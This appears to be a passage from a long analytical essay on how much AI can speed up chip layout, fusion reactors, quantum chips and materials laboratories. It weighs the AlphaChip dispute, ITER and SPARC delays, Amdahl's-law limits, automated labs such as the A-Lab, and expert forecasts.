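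Pre-training did help with a much larger design, made of four copies of Ariane with 532 macros in all. Training from scratch failed completely, while Google's pre-trained network found a layout. But it took 189 hours, and the layout needed an estimated 14% more wire than one that simulated annealing found in ten hours.

The second objection was that the San Diego group had used too little computing power. It used 26 programs to collect experience, where Google used 512, and eight graphics chips, where Google used 16. Cheng and colleagues raised the number of collecting programs to 256 and ran the training for longer, but kept eight graphics chips. Both sides cite the same earlier Google paper, which recommends the eight-chip setup but also shows that quality improves with more chips. The paper's tests stopped at eight chips, so they can't show whether 16 would have done better.

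Goldie and colleagues also said that Cheng and colleagues had stopped training too early, citing training curves that had not levelled off. Cheng's group responded by training for twice the recommended number of rounds and restarting runs that failed. This mostly answers the objection, although identical runs can still succeed or fail by chance.

The last objection was that the test chips were out of date. The 2023 study used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities. The new study added an academic model of a 7-nanometre process and Google's public version of Ariane, which uses a real 7-nanometre process. On Google's version, the San Diego run of AlphaChip scored 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google had published, so the group was probably running the program correctly. Simulated annealing scored 0.750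 and needed 14% less wire. But the public files lack the data needed to calculate speed or power, so nobody outside Google can say how the finished section would perform.

Cheng and colleagues also left DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for arranging the standard cells, out of their main tests because they were checking the claims made in 2021. Their results are therefore better evidence about the original method than about the best version available today.

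### What outsiders cannot check

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is a blind study from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU sections, the responsible engineer ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements instead of proxy scores, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. The study was well designed, but Google has not released the TPU sections and says its software licences forbid publishing comparisons with the commercial tools.

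Both sides could be right about the chips they tested. AlphaChip may do poorly on other processors but well on TPUs, since Google pre-trained it on similar sections. Testing this would require the TPU sections or disguised versions of them, but Goldie and colleagues say that modern chip designs are too commercially sensitive to share. They also complain that Cheng and colleagues didn't supply files needed to repeat the 2023 tests. Cheng's group has since published its data and scripts, apart from some protected details of one technology.

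Google could still publish more results on open designs. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that the magazine asked for such results and did not get them. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told the magazine that across 18 designs Google's method needed on average 35% more wire than RePlAce, based on the San Diego group's work. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by outsiders. Goldie and colleagues say a second team at Google reproduced the results before releasing the code.

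### Accusations and a lawsuit

Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, gives the harshest criticism in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He points out that the "under six hours" figure excludes pre-training, that the *Nature* paper does not report how skilled the human designers were or how hard they tried, and that the proxy score does not measure timing, which the paper claims to improve. Restricting macros to a coarse grid can also push them apart. On one old IBM design, the resulting layout needed 60% more wire than RePlAce's.

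Few of the experts in this dispute are neutral. The IBM result comes from an unpublished paper by a second group at Google. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found the paper's conclusions unsupported, and that Markov did not disclose that he was a co-author. Markov also works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), a longer version of the critique, does disclose that job. It also says that Kahng supervised Markov's doctorate and reviewed the *Nature* paper. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the programs that AlphaChip was supposed to have beaten.

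Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google manager who had challenged the research internally, lost his job in March 2022 and sued the company. He alleged that the research was fraudulent. Goldie and colleagues deny this and quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee admitted he had no evidence of fraud. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). It is unclear whether the case has since been decided or settled.

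*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 and reviewed it again. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum. One of its editors wrote to the researchers that there was "little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* let the paper stand, but that does not establish that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives.

### When a good score makes a worse chip

In the BlackParrot table, the human experts have the worst proxy score but the least lateness, while simulated annealing has the best score but the most lateness. To see how common such mismatches are, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with fairly good scores, and calculated the final measurements for each. In any pair of layouts, the one with the better score had shorter wires about 70% of the time and less total lateness about 55% of the time, the latter only slightly above the 50%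 expected by chance.

Goldie and colleagues reply that proxies in machine learning are often weak. Language models, for example, learn by guessing the next word, which is a noisy guide to what people want from them. They also criticise the 2023 study for looking only at layouts with good scores. This criticism is partly fair, because the score may still separate bad layouts from decent ones. But someone who wants the best layout has to choose among good ones, where the score is least useful.

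Other methods have the same weakness. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChiPBench, a test that takes 20 circuits through the whole design process. The researchers tried six methods they class as AI, including simulated annealing, and found the final results unsatisfactory. They think the methods neglect how regular a layout is and how data flow through it.

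The table below shows results from Wang, Geng and colleagues' 2024 preprint relative to OpenROAD, a free conventional design program. Values below 1 are better than OpenROAD's. The first column is the proxy, an estimate of the wire length between macros.

| Method | Proxy | Final wire length | Total lateness | Number of late paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
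| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Five of the six methods beat OpenROAD on the proxy score, but only AutoDMP produced shorter wires, and its total lateness was 54% higher than OpenROAD's. MaskPlace had by far the worst proxy score but the fewest late paths. All six methods produced layouts that used slightly more power than OpenROAD's. On one version of Ariane, AutoDMP shortened the wires by 17% but more than tripled the total lateness. Timing depends on the few wires on the slowest paths, and a program can make those longer while reducing the total wire length.

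ChiPBench did not test AlphaChip, and of the methods it did test, only ChiPFormer and MaskPlace use reinforcement learning. Only eight of the 20 circuits in the 2024 version contain macros, so it provides less evidence on macro placement than the total suggests. Its findings on proxies do agree with the San Diego results.

### AI agents that design more of the chip

Even a perfect placement program would not shorten a chip project by much. If macro placement takes six weeks of an 18-month project, doing it instantly would shorten the project by about 8%. AI agents built on language models could save more time, because they can also write the code that describes a circuit, test it and fix mistakes. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) surveys this work (EDA, or electronic design automation, is the industry's name for its software). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites new agent products from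 Cadence and Siemens, and a test called HWE-Bench in which agents repair real hardware bugs.

OpenAI used AI to help design a chip called Jalapeño and developed it in half the typical time, according to *This is how AI should be used* (Roach, 2026). If AI was responsible for the whole saving, Amdahl's law implies that it sped up work that normally takes at least half of the project's time. That would be a much larger effect than anyone has claimed for layout alone. But no second team designed the same chip without AI, so an experienced team or a simpler design could account for part of the difference. AI design tools also don't shorten the time a factory needs to make the chip.

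### What commercial use can show

Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would never put inferior layouts into a multibillion-dollar product to support a research paper. They add that the TPU engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after it was beating human experts on the measurements. This is a good argument that the layouts are useful, because engineers who have to deliver a working chip kept choosing them, and chose more in each generation.

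Commercial use is weaker evidence that AlphaChip is the best method. Engineers can try several methods on each section and keep AlphaChip's layout only where it is better, and Google has not said how many sections each TPU has. A company may also prefer its own program because it can adapt the program freely and its staff know it well. If commercial use proved superiority, there would be a stronger case for the tools from Cadence and Synopsys, which chipmakers have used for far more chips.

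Even if AlphaChip's critics are right, AI may still improve on conventional methods elsewhere. Engineers have worked on macro placement for more than half a century, so a new method has to beat very good old ones. Younger fields may offer more room for improvement, but comparisons there need the same care. Some of the AI plasma controllers had no well-tuned conventional controller to be compared with, just as AlphaChip's critics say that the methods it was first compared with were weak.

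### Reactors and quantum chips

Stellarator design is the part of fusion most like chip layout. Both use a score as a proxy for what engineers want. Stellarator designers, for example, may score a design on quasisymmetry when they want an affordable machine that keeps its plasma hot. Chip designers can check whether a layout that scores well is good by running trusted software, which chipmakers have tested against many generations of real chips. Nobody has comparable software for a power plant's plasma, and building a stellarator to check one design takes many years.

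Quantum chips are closer to ordinary ones. Designers have to arrange qubits and control lines, and much of that work is also layout under known physical laws. Engineers also have to tune each finished chip, but they can judge their adjustments by how often the results of error checks change, which is a better proxy than chip designers have. On Google's Willow chip, that rate closely followed the logical error rate for small adjustments.

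## How fast experiments and construction can go

Even the best design for a tokamak or a quantum chip still has to be built and tested. AI could shorten a project enormously if thinking takes up most of the time, but it will help much less if most of the time goes to building and waiting, unless it also reduces how often people have to build and wait.

### ITER and SPARC

Construction of ITER began in 2010, with the first plasma planned for 2018, according to NEI Magazine. In 2016 the project moved that date to 2025, and in 2024 it dropped the 2025 test and planned to start proper research in 2034 instead. The nine years between those dates overstate the delay because the two milestones are not equivalent. *The ITER project progress* (Becoulet, 2025) explains that the 2025 plasma would have been a brief test at 100,000 amperes, less than 1% of the machine's full current, with many parts still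 missing. The more important milestones have slipped by three or four years since 2016.

In 2020, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and its partners at MIT expected to start building SPARC the next spring and finish in three or four years, Fountain reported in *Compact nuclear fusion reactor is ‘very likely to work,’ studies suggest*. By March 2024, the plan was to finish in 2025 and make the first plasma in 2026, according to *Core performance predictions in projected SPARC first-campaign plasmas with nonlinear CGYRO* (2024). In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the first plasma was expected in 2027. Kaufman reported in July, in *‘It’ll take more’*, that the machine should be assembled in early to mid-2027.

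| Milestone | Earlier plan | Plan in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| ITER, deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |
| SPARC, construction finished | 2024 or 2025 | Early to mid-2027 | 2 to 3 years |
| SPARC, first plasma | 2026 | 2027 | About 1 year |

SPARC could slip further. Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), said it was 60% complete in July 2025 (Mumgaard (2025), in *Our Fusion Future*) and told Congress that September that it was over 70% complete (Mumgaard (2025)). By late July 2026 it had reached about 80%. At the pace of those last ten months, the remaining fifth would take until about spring 2028. But the percentage is a poor guide to the finish date. It combines engineering, procurement, manufacturing and assembly, as CFS's *Our SPARC fusion facility is now about 75% done* explains,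 and these need not advance evenly. In late August Shankland still wrote that CFS would start operating SPARC "in coming months".

### What caused the delays

Becoulet blames ITER's delay on late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, Covid and plans that were unrealistic from the start. NEI Magazine describes the two worst defects. Chlorine left over from manufacturing corroded the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, and workers had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe. Welding shrank and bent the steel sections of the vacuum vessel, so edges that should have met were up to two centimetres out. The first of the machine's nine modules took 18 months to assemble. The team lowered it into place in May 2022 and had to remove it for repair 14 months later, NEI Magazine reports.

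None of these problems involved plasma physics, so a better plasma simulation would not have saved any time. AI might still have helped. Careful inspection can catch chlorine residue and a bent edge, and catching them in the factory would have saved years. It is hard to know how much of this AI would have caught, since people could also have caught it and did not.

Practice has helped as well. ITER's teams installed the fifth module in May 2026, the sixth in July and the seventh in November. The sixth was almost six months ahead of schedule, according to ITER (2026). The last two should be installed by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). How long the remaining work takes depends partly on regulators. In June, ITER (2026) announced that the French nuclear safety authority had agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel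 from rules written for pressure equipment, which saves time and money.

The causes of SPARC's delay are less clear. Getting the vacuum vessel to the site took years of coordination and a new supply chain, according to *Half of SPARC’s heart, a 48-ton steel vessel, arrives at CFS*, from Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). The superconducting tape looked like a bigger risk, because CFS estimated in 2018 that the industry would have to grow about 40-fold to supply SPARC. Brandon Sorbom, the company's chief scientist, says in *CFS Co-founder Brandon Sorbom answers fusion questions in recent ‘ask me anything’* that suppliers managed it and the project has never had to wait for tape.

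Once SPARC runs, experiments on it will be scarce too. A pulse will last about ten seconds, followed by a wait of between 30 minutes and a few hours. Sorbom says the magnets should survive roughly 10,000 pulses with deuterium alone and 3,000 with deuterium and tritium. Together, those pulses add up to about 36 hours of plasma over the machine's life. An AI controller that learns by trial and error could train on that much simulated plasma time in a morning.

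### Waiting for neutrons and tritium

Engineers measure neutron damage in *displacements per atom* (dpa), the average number of times neutrons knock each atom out of place. In steel, one megawatt of neutron power per square metre of wall causes about 10 dpa in a year of continuous operation. A compact plant spreads its neutrons over less wall, so damage builds up faster.

The main facility meant to test materials at such doses is IFMIF-DONES, which is under construction near Granada in Spain and should start operating around 2034. Its accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei into a stream of liquid lithium to produce neutrons with energies similar to those from fusion. Its designers want to reach 50 dpa in about three years in a volume of about a tenth of a litre, and 20 dpa in about two and a half years in a volume three times as large. If handling and testing the radioactive samples takes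 another year, the first results at 50 dpa would arrive around 2038. Results from a second round of samples, chosen based on the first, would arrive around 2042.

CFS doesn't intend to wait for separate materials tests before building ARC, its first power plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), ARC is due to deliver electricity in the early 2030s. Its vacuum vessel is replaceable, so the plant would serve as its own materials test. This is a reasonable way to save time, but discovering a problem in a power plant would be expensive.

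Sometimes a quicker test is good enough. Beams of charged particles can damage a material as much in days as a reactor does in years, though only in a layer a few thousandths of a millimetre deep. Sorbom, who wrote a doctoral thesis on this subject, argues that such beams are a fair substitute for neutrons in tests of superconductors, because the damage depends mostly on the cascade of displaced atoms and hardly on which particle started it. The argument is weaker for steel, where much of the harm comes from helium that the neutrons create. Researchers can inject helium with a second beam, but they still learn little about how a thick weld will crack.

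Tests of tritium production are at an early stage. In 2024 Rémi Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues at MIT exposed 100 millilitres of molten salt to 14 MeV neutrons and measured how much tritium came out. They got about one tritium atom for every 3,000 neutrons, because most neutrons missed such a small sample or passed straight through it. A power plant needs more than one per neutron. The amount agreed fairly well with calculation, but most of the tritium came out as hydrogen gas rather than the corrosive fluoride the researchers had expected.

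In Britain, the UK Atomic Energy Authority is preparing larger tests through its LIBRTI programme, which CFS joined in July 2026 as its first international company (World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins UKAEA's tritium blanket testing programme* (2026)). ITER will test sections of blanket on a real fusion machine, but it won't use tritium until 2039. Sorbom calls tritium breeding an engineering risk and not a scientific one, which is fair, but most of ITER's delays also came from engineering problems.

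### Making a new quantum chip

Tuning a quantum chip takes hours or days, but replacing it takes months. Engineers have to design the new chip, deposit and etch layers of metal, make the junctions, cut the wafer, and connect the chip to its wiring. They then cool it for a few days before taking measurements. Better materials are the most likely way to stop qubits from drifting, but testing each one requires making a new chip.

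Suppose that one round takes 20 weeks: six for design, ten for fabrication, one for packaging and cooling, and three for measurement and analysis. (These figures are rough, and laboratories differ a lot.) If AI makes design, measurement and analysis ten times as fast, those nine weeks become less than one. The whole round still takes almost 12 weeks, so it is only 1.7 times as fast.

Halving the fabrication time would then save another five weeks, for a total speedup of 2.9. This is realistic, because better equipment has already produced a similar gain at IBM. In November 2025 the company said that moving production of its quantum chips to an advanced factory in Albany, New York, had at least halved the time it needs to build a new processor and allowed it to try several designs at once.

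### The ceiling on the speedup

The chip example is another case of Amdahl's law, which also covers work that gets faster without becoming instant. Let a project take one unit of time, and let AI make a share f of it s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − f, while the accelerated share takes f/s. The project as a whole therefore goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. With f = 0.4 and s = 10, that is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 1/0.6, or 1.67. With f = 0.8 and s = 10 the speedup is 3.6, and the ceiling is 5.

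SPARC gives a rough idea of f, the share of a project's time that AI could speed up, for a fusion machine. CFS started in 2018, began construction in 2021 and should finish in 2027, nine years in total. If the first three years had been pure thought, f would be one third and the maximum speedup 1.5 times. CFS spent much of that time building and testing a magnet, which lowers f, but construction includes a lot of design, planning and paperwork, which raises it. If AI could also do half of the work in the six years of construction, f would be two thirds and the maximum speedup 3 times.

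The formula assumes that AI leaves the number of rounds unchanged. If a project consists of similar rounds of designing, building and testing, and AI cuts their number to a fraction r of what it was, the speedup becomes

1 / (r × ((1 − f) + f/s))

because every round saved removes its building time as well as its thinking time.

| Share of time AI speeds up | Rounds still needed | Speedup if s = 10 | Ceiling |
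|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 40% | Half | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 40% | A quarter | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 80% | All | 3.6 | 5 |
| 80% | Half | 7.1 | 10 |
| 80% | A quarter | 14 | 20 |

Halving the number of rounds speeds up the first kind of project more than infinitely fast thinking does. This is the best argument for expecting large gains from AI. But one round always remains, because somebody has to build the working version. A quantum chip may go through dozens of rounds, so r could become very small, but ITER has only one round.

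Fusion developers would save the most time by skipping a whole machine. If simulations had been good enough for CFS to go straight to ARC, it could have saved most of the nine years that SPARC will have taken. Nobody at the company suggests this, and with good reason, since the formulas for energy confinement still give different predictions even for SPARC.

### Amodei's limits and the economists' weak links

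Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the best-known list of such limits in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a field achieves if it gets more intelligence and nothing else changes. Amodei names five things that can keep the returns low:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and metals age at a certain rate, and some experiments can't start until others have finished.
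- Data may be missing. Particle physicists are already very clever, and what they lack is results from larger accelerators.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent being could not predict them far ahead.
- People get in the way, through laws, habits and reluctance to change.
- Physical laws make some things impossible.

Fusion faces clear examples of the first four limits: neutron damage, the missing data on self-heated plasmas, turbulence, and ITER's dealings with its regulator. Amodei is still optimistic because he thinks that only the physical laws are absolute and that an intelligent system will in time find ways around the other limits, for example by inventing faster experiments. In biology, he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, a roughly tenfold speedup.

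Part of the case for that number is that good ideas often come later than they could have. Biologists knew about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes. More intelligence might have shortened that wait. Compact tokamaks are a less encouraging example, because physicists had the idea and the superconductors long before 2018, but no industry could make enough good superconducting tape.

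Economists call this a problem of *weak links*. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, one bad component can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied a related idea to AI, arguing that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

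Their models use a formula that, for one kind of work sped up s times and another left alone, gives a speedup of

(f × s^ρ + (1 − f))^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. With ρ = −1 the formula is Amdahl's law, so f = 0.4 and s = 10 give a speedup of 1.56. If ρ is a very large negative number, the two kinds of work cannot replace each other at all, and the project goes no faster. As ρ approaches zero, the speedup approaches s^f, or 2.5, and no longer has a ceiling. A millionfold increase in thinking speed would then make the project 250 times as fast.

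Much of the disagreement about AI and technology is about the value of ρ, though few people put it that way. Someone who thinks good enough simulations can replace most experiments believes that ρ is near zero or positive. Chip layout supports that view because designers can check nearly everything in software, but a weld in a reactor wall supports the opposite view.

### Better choices, parallel tests, robots and money

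Supporters of the strong form have several ways to improve a weak link directly. One is to use AI to choose more informative experiments, which lowers r. For example, Microsoft's MatterGen proposes crystals that meet a list of requirements, and its MatterSim predicts their behaviour thousands of times as fast as older programs, according to an ITER article. The article suggests that this could save years of trial and error.

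Running tests in parallel saves time when no test depends on the result of another. If engineers tested 20 candidate steels for four years each, one after another, they would need 80 years. Testing all 20 in the neutron beam at once would take four. More neutron sources would let them test more steels, but the wait would still be four years. Parallel tests also require people to think of the right candidates in advance, and AI is valuable here because it can generate and sort candidates.

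Robots and better factories speed up the physical work. A CFS executive says in E&E News' *Fusion is ready. Is Trump's Washington?* that making the flat layers of a SPARC magnet once took months and now takes one shift. If AI made 40% of a project ten times as fast and the rest didn't change, the whole project would go 1.56 times as fast. If machines also made the other 60% three times as fast, it would go 4.2 times as fast. CFS's improvement seems to come more from ordinary industrial practice than from AI, but AI could help design and run such factories.

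Money can buy all of these, and if AI makes thinking cheap, investors have more reason to spend on whatever is still scarce. CFS has raised $4 billion. "Fusion takes machines. It takes capital. It takes building things," Mumgaard told Kaufman. But ITER has been well funded by the standards of science and still had to wait for its vacuum vessel. Europe finished its last section only in October 2026 (World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026)).

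### The A-Lab

In automated laboratories, AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out around the clock. The most famous is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

The target compounds came from the Materials Project, a public database, and Google DeepMind, whose calculations suggested they would be stable. A program trained on published recipes picked the starting powders and the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Another program identified the product from the X-ray pattern. If less than half of the product was the target, the system tried another recipe. Only 37% of the 355 recipes it tried produced their targets,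 so it mattered that the system could keep trying.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, doubted the results within days. In 2024 Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues went through the products one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the X-ray analysis was too poor to show what the powder contained. The calculations also ignored disorder. They assumed that each element has its own places in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same places at random, and the result is frequently a compound that chemists already know. The ordered and disordered versions have almost the same X-ray pattern, except that the ordered one has a few extra faint peaks. Leeman and colleagues estimated that ignoring disorder accounted for about two thirds of the claimed successes.

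Ceder answered that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. The A-Lab did show that robots can make powders for weeks without help. Its main claim was speed, and it made two or three compounds a day. But it couldn't establish whether they were new, so people still had to check them, which is the slowest part of the work.

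The same weakness affects predictions. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME program listed 381,000 new crystals that should be stable. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little in it that was both new and useful. Microsoft's researchers asked their MatterGen model for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, had one of its proposals made, and measured 169, which is a good result for a first attempt. In that crystal, too, two of the metals were randomly mixed across the same positions.

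### Automated laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Later laboratories have mostly pursued results that are easier to verify than novelty. In 2025 Zhen Zhang and colleagues at MIT described CRESt, a system that searched for a better fuel-cell catalyst. In three months it tried more than 900 mixtures and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best mixture contained eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. This claim is much harder to dispute than the A-Lab's because a fuel cell's power can be measured directly, although much of the gain per dollar came from using less of an expensive metal.

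A group at North Carolina State University sped up the measurements themselves. Its laboratory makes tiny semiconductor crystals in liquid flowing through a thin tube. Earlier versions measured each reaction only after it had finished. In 2025 Fernando Delgado-Licona and colleagues instead varied the ingredients continuously and measured the flow every half second, which gave at least ten times as much data in the same time. This is the kind of workaround Amodei has in mind, though people devised this one, not AI.

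In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds, which lowered the cost of making a protein by 40%. Each round contained thousands of tests, so the laboratory gained far more from running them in parallel than it could have from faster planning between rounds.

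The best overall measure comes from a 2025 review by Adedire Adesiji, Keith Brown and colleagues, which collected studies comparing an AI's choice of experiments with a simpler strategy. The AI typically needed about a sixth as many experiments to reach the same result, and its advantage tended to grow with the number of ingredients or settings. If this also cut the number of rounds to a sixth, a project with f = 0.4 and s = 10 would go about nine times as fast, close to what Amodei expects for biology. However, the simpler strategy was often to choose at random or work through a grid, and an experienced chemist would usually do better than that. Skipping experiments also reduces the number of rounds only if people would otherwise have done them one after another.

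In all of these laboratories, a test takes between less than a second and about a day. Tests this short suit catalysts, battery materials and perhaps some of the films in quantum chips, although researchers can see a film's effect on a qubit only after they have made and cooled the chip. Reactor steel takes much longer to test. Even if AI chose samples for IFMIF-DONES six times as well as people do, those samples would still have to spend about three years in the beam.

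## Surveys, forecasts and official targets

Experts have forecast when fusion power and large quantum computers will arrive, and others have forecast when very capable AI will. Hardly anyone has asked them how much AI would speed up fusion or quantum computing.

### When a quantum computer will break encryption

The longest-running survey is by Mosca and Piani for the Global Risk Institute in Canada. Since 2019 they have asked experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in under 24 hours. In the latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, dated March 2026, a group of 26 experts put the chance at 28 to 49% within ten years and 51 to 70% within 15.

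Each expert picks a broad band, such as 30 to 70%. The lower end of each range is the average if every expert is at the bottom of their band, and the upper end is the average if every expert is at the top, so these ranges are not margins of error.

A year earlier the ten-year figures were 14% and 34%, so both rose by about 15 points. The ten-year window now ends a year later, which accounts for four or five points of the rise, judging by the gap between the ten-year and 15-year answers. The rest could reflect real developments in the field or a change in who answered.

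Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum consultancy, criticises the survey in PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026). The panel has shrunk from 37 experts in 2023 to 26, and none is based in China. Ivezic also says that two or three people changing bands could produce a dramatic jump, which seems exaggerated. One person moving up from the 5-to-30% band to the next raises the upper average by about 1.5 points (40 points divided by 26 people), so a 15-point jump would take about ten such moves. Ivezic's better objection is that the survey closed before several important results, including the estimate that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could be enough.

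Individual forecasts from 2026 for a code-breaking quantum computer give dates more than 20 years apart. According to Ivezic (2026), in *Aaronson Warns*, Scott Aaronson reported in April that hardware experts now expect one by around 2029. Project Eleven (2026), a company that works to protect cryptocurrencies from quantum computers, gives 2033 as its main scenario, 2030 as its optimistic one and 2042 as its pessimistic one. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, finds that expert surveys centre on 2038 to 2040, while a physics-based model gives a date near 2052.

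Some of these forecasters sell protection against the machines they predict. *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026) argues that businesses must switch to new encryption urgently, and Membrey's employer sells such protection too. But governments give similar advice. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of the country's most sensitive systems to switch "immediately", and the US standards agency, NIST, wants vulnerable encryption phased out after 2030 and disallowed after 2035. An attacker can store encrypted data today and read it years later, so even a fairly small chance of a code-breaking machine is a good reason to move early, and these deadlines are not predictions of when one will arrive.

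*AI is accelerating arrival of Q-Day* (2026), by the consultancy PwC, attributes the falling hardware requirements to better algorithms and error correction, "with help from AI". AI contributed little or nothing to the best-known reduction, from 20 million qubits to under a million. AI may threaten encryption more directly by finding weaknesses in the mathematics. Membrey describes a new line of attack, found by an Anthropic model, on the replacement encryption, though it does not break any version in use. An attack of this kind would need no quantum computer, so it could make the forecasts irrelevant.

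### What fusion companies expect

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, surveys fusion companies every year. In 2025, 84% of those that answered expected fusion electricity on the grid before the end of the 2030s, and 53% expected it by 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. In 2026 the association surveyed 56 companies, and about 70% expected a first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026).

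The companies do not seem to have become more optimistic as AI improved. In the 2023 survey (Fusion Industry Association, 2024), 25 of 40 companies, or 63%, expected power on the grid by 2035, ten points more than in 2025. The comparison is rough because different companies answered each time. The fall from 84 to 70% may also come from a change of question, since "commercial" electricity is a harder target than any electricity. The 2023 survey asked separately when a plant would be cheap and efficient enough to be commercially viable.

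These companies also need investors. They raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most since the association began counting, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). A year earlier, 83% said that raising money was difficult, and the typical company needed another $700 million for its first pilot plant, Power Technology reports. A company would struggle to raise that much if it told investors that fusion was 30 years away. People who believe fusion is that far away are also unlikely to start a fusion company.

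The 2023 question was "When will the first fusion plant deliver electricity to the grid?" A company's answer of 2035 would not show whether it was counting on AI, stronger magnets or more money.

There seems to be no comparable survey for atomically precise manufacturing, and the closest substitute is an informal poll at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 25% chance that weapons made with molecular nanotechnology would kill at least a million people before 2100. Anyone who gave that answer must have thought there was at least a 25% chance that the technology would exist by then. But the participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and few of them worked on the relevant chemistry.

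### What people expect of AI

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of the American public. It found that 91% of the staff who answered and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

The question was about when AI could technically do the task as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone used it that way. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the surveys. Morning Consult, a polling company, questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel between 11 and 23 August, asking half about 2030 and half about 2027. Anthropic questioned 1,334 of its staff between 9 and 12 August. The adults could answer "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out of the percentages. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September,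 the public's figure rose from 39% to 44%.

Anthropic's staff know the technology unusually well, but people who doubt AI's prospects are less likely to work there. Many employees probably also own shares in the company, which was preparing to go public that autumn.

A Nobel-level discovery is also a long way from a working machine. The discoverers of the cuprate superconductors won the Nobel Prize in 1987, about 30 years before engineers could get enough good cuprate tape to build a compact tokamak.

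The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates for a much harder goal. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. These answers do not contradict those of Anthropic's staff, because an AI could make one great discovery long before it could do every office job.

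Small differences in wording can change what a number means. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the same panel's first results, said that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI doing years of research in days or weeks. A reader objected that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose it without believing that rapid progress had a 23% chance of happening. The organisers later corrected how they had reported the result.

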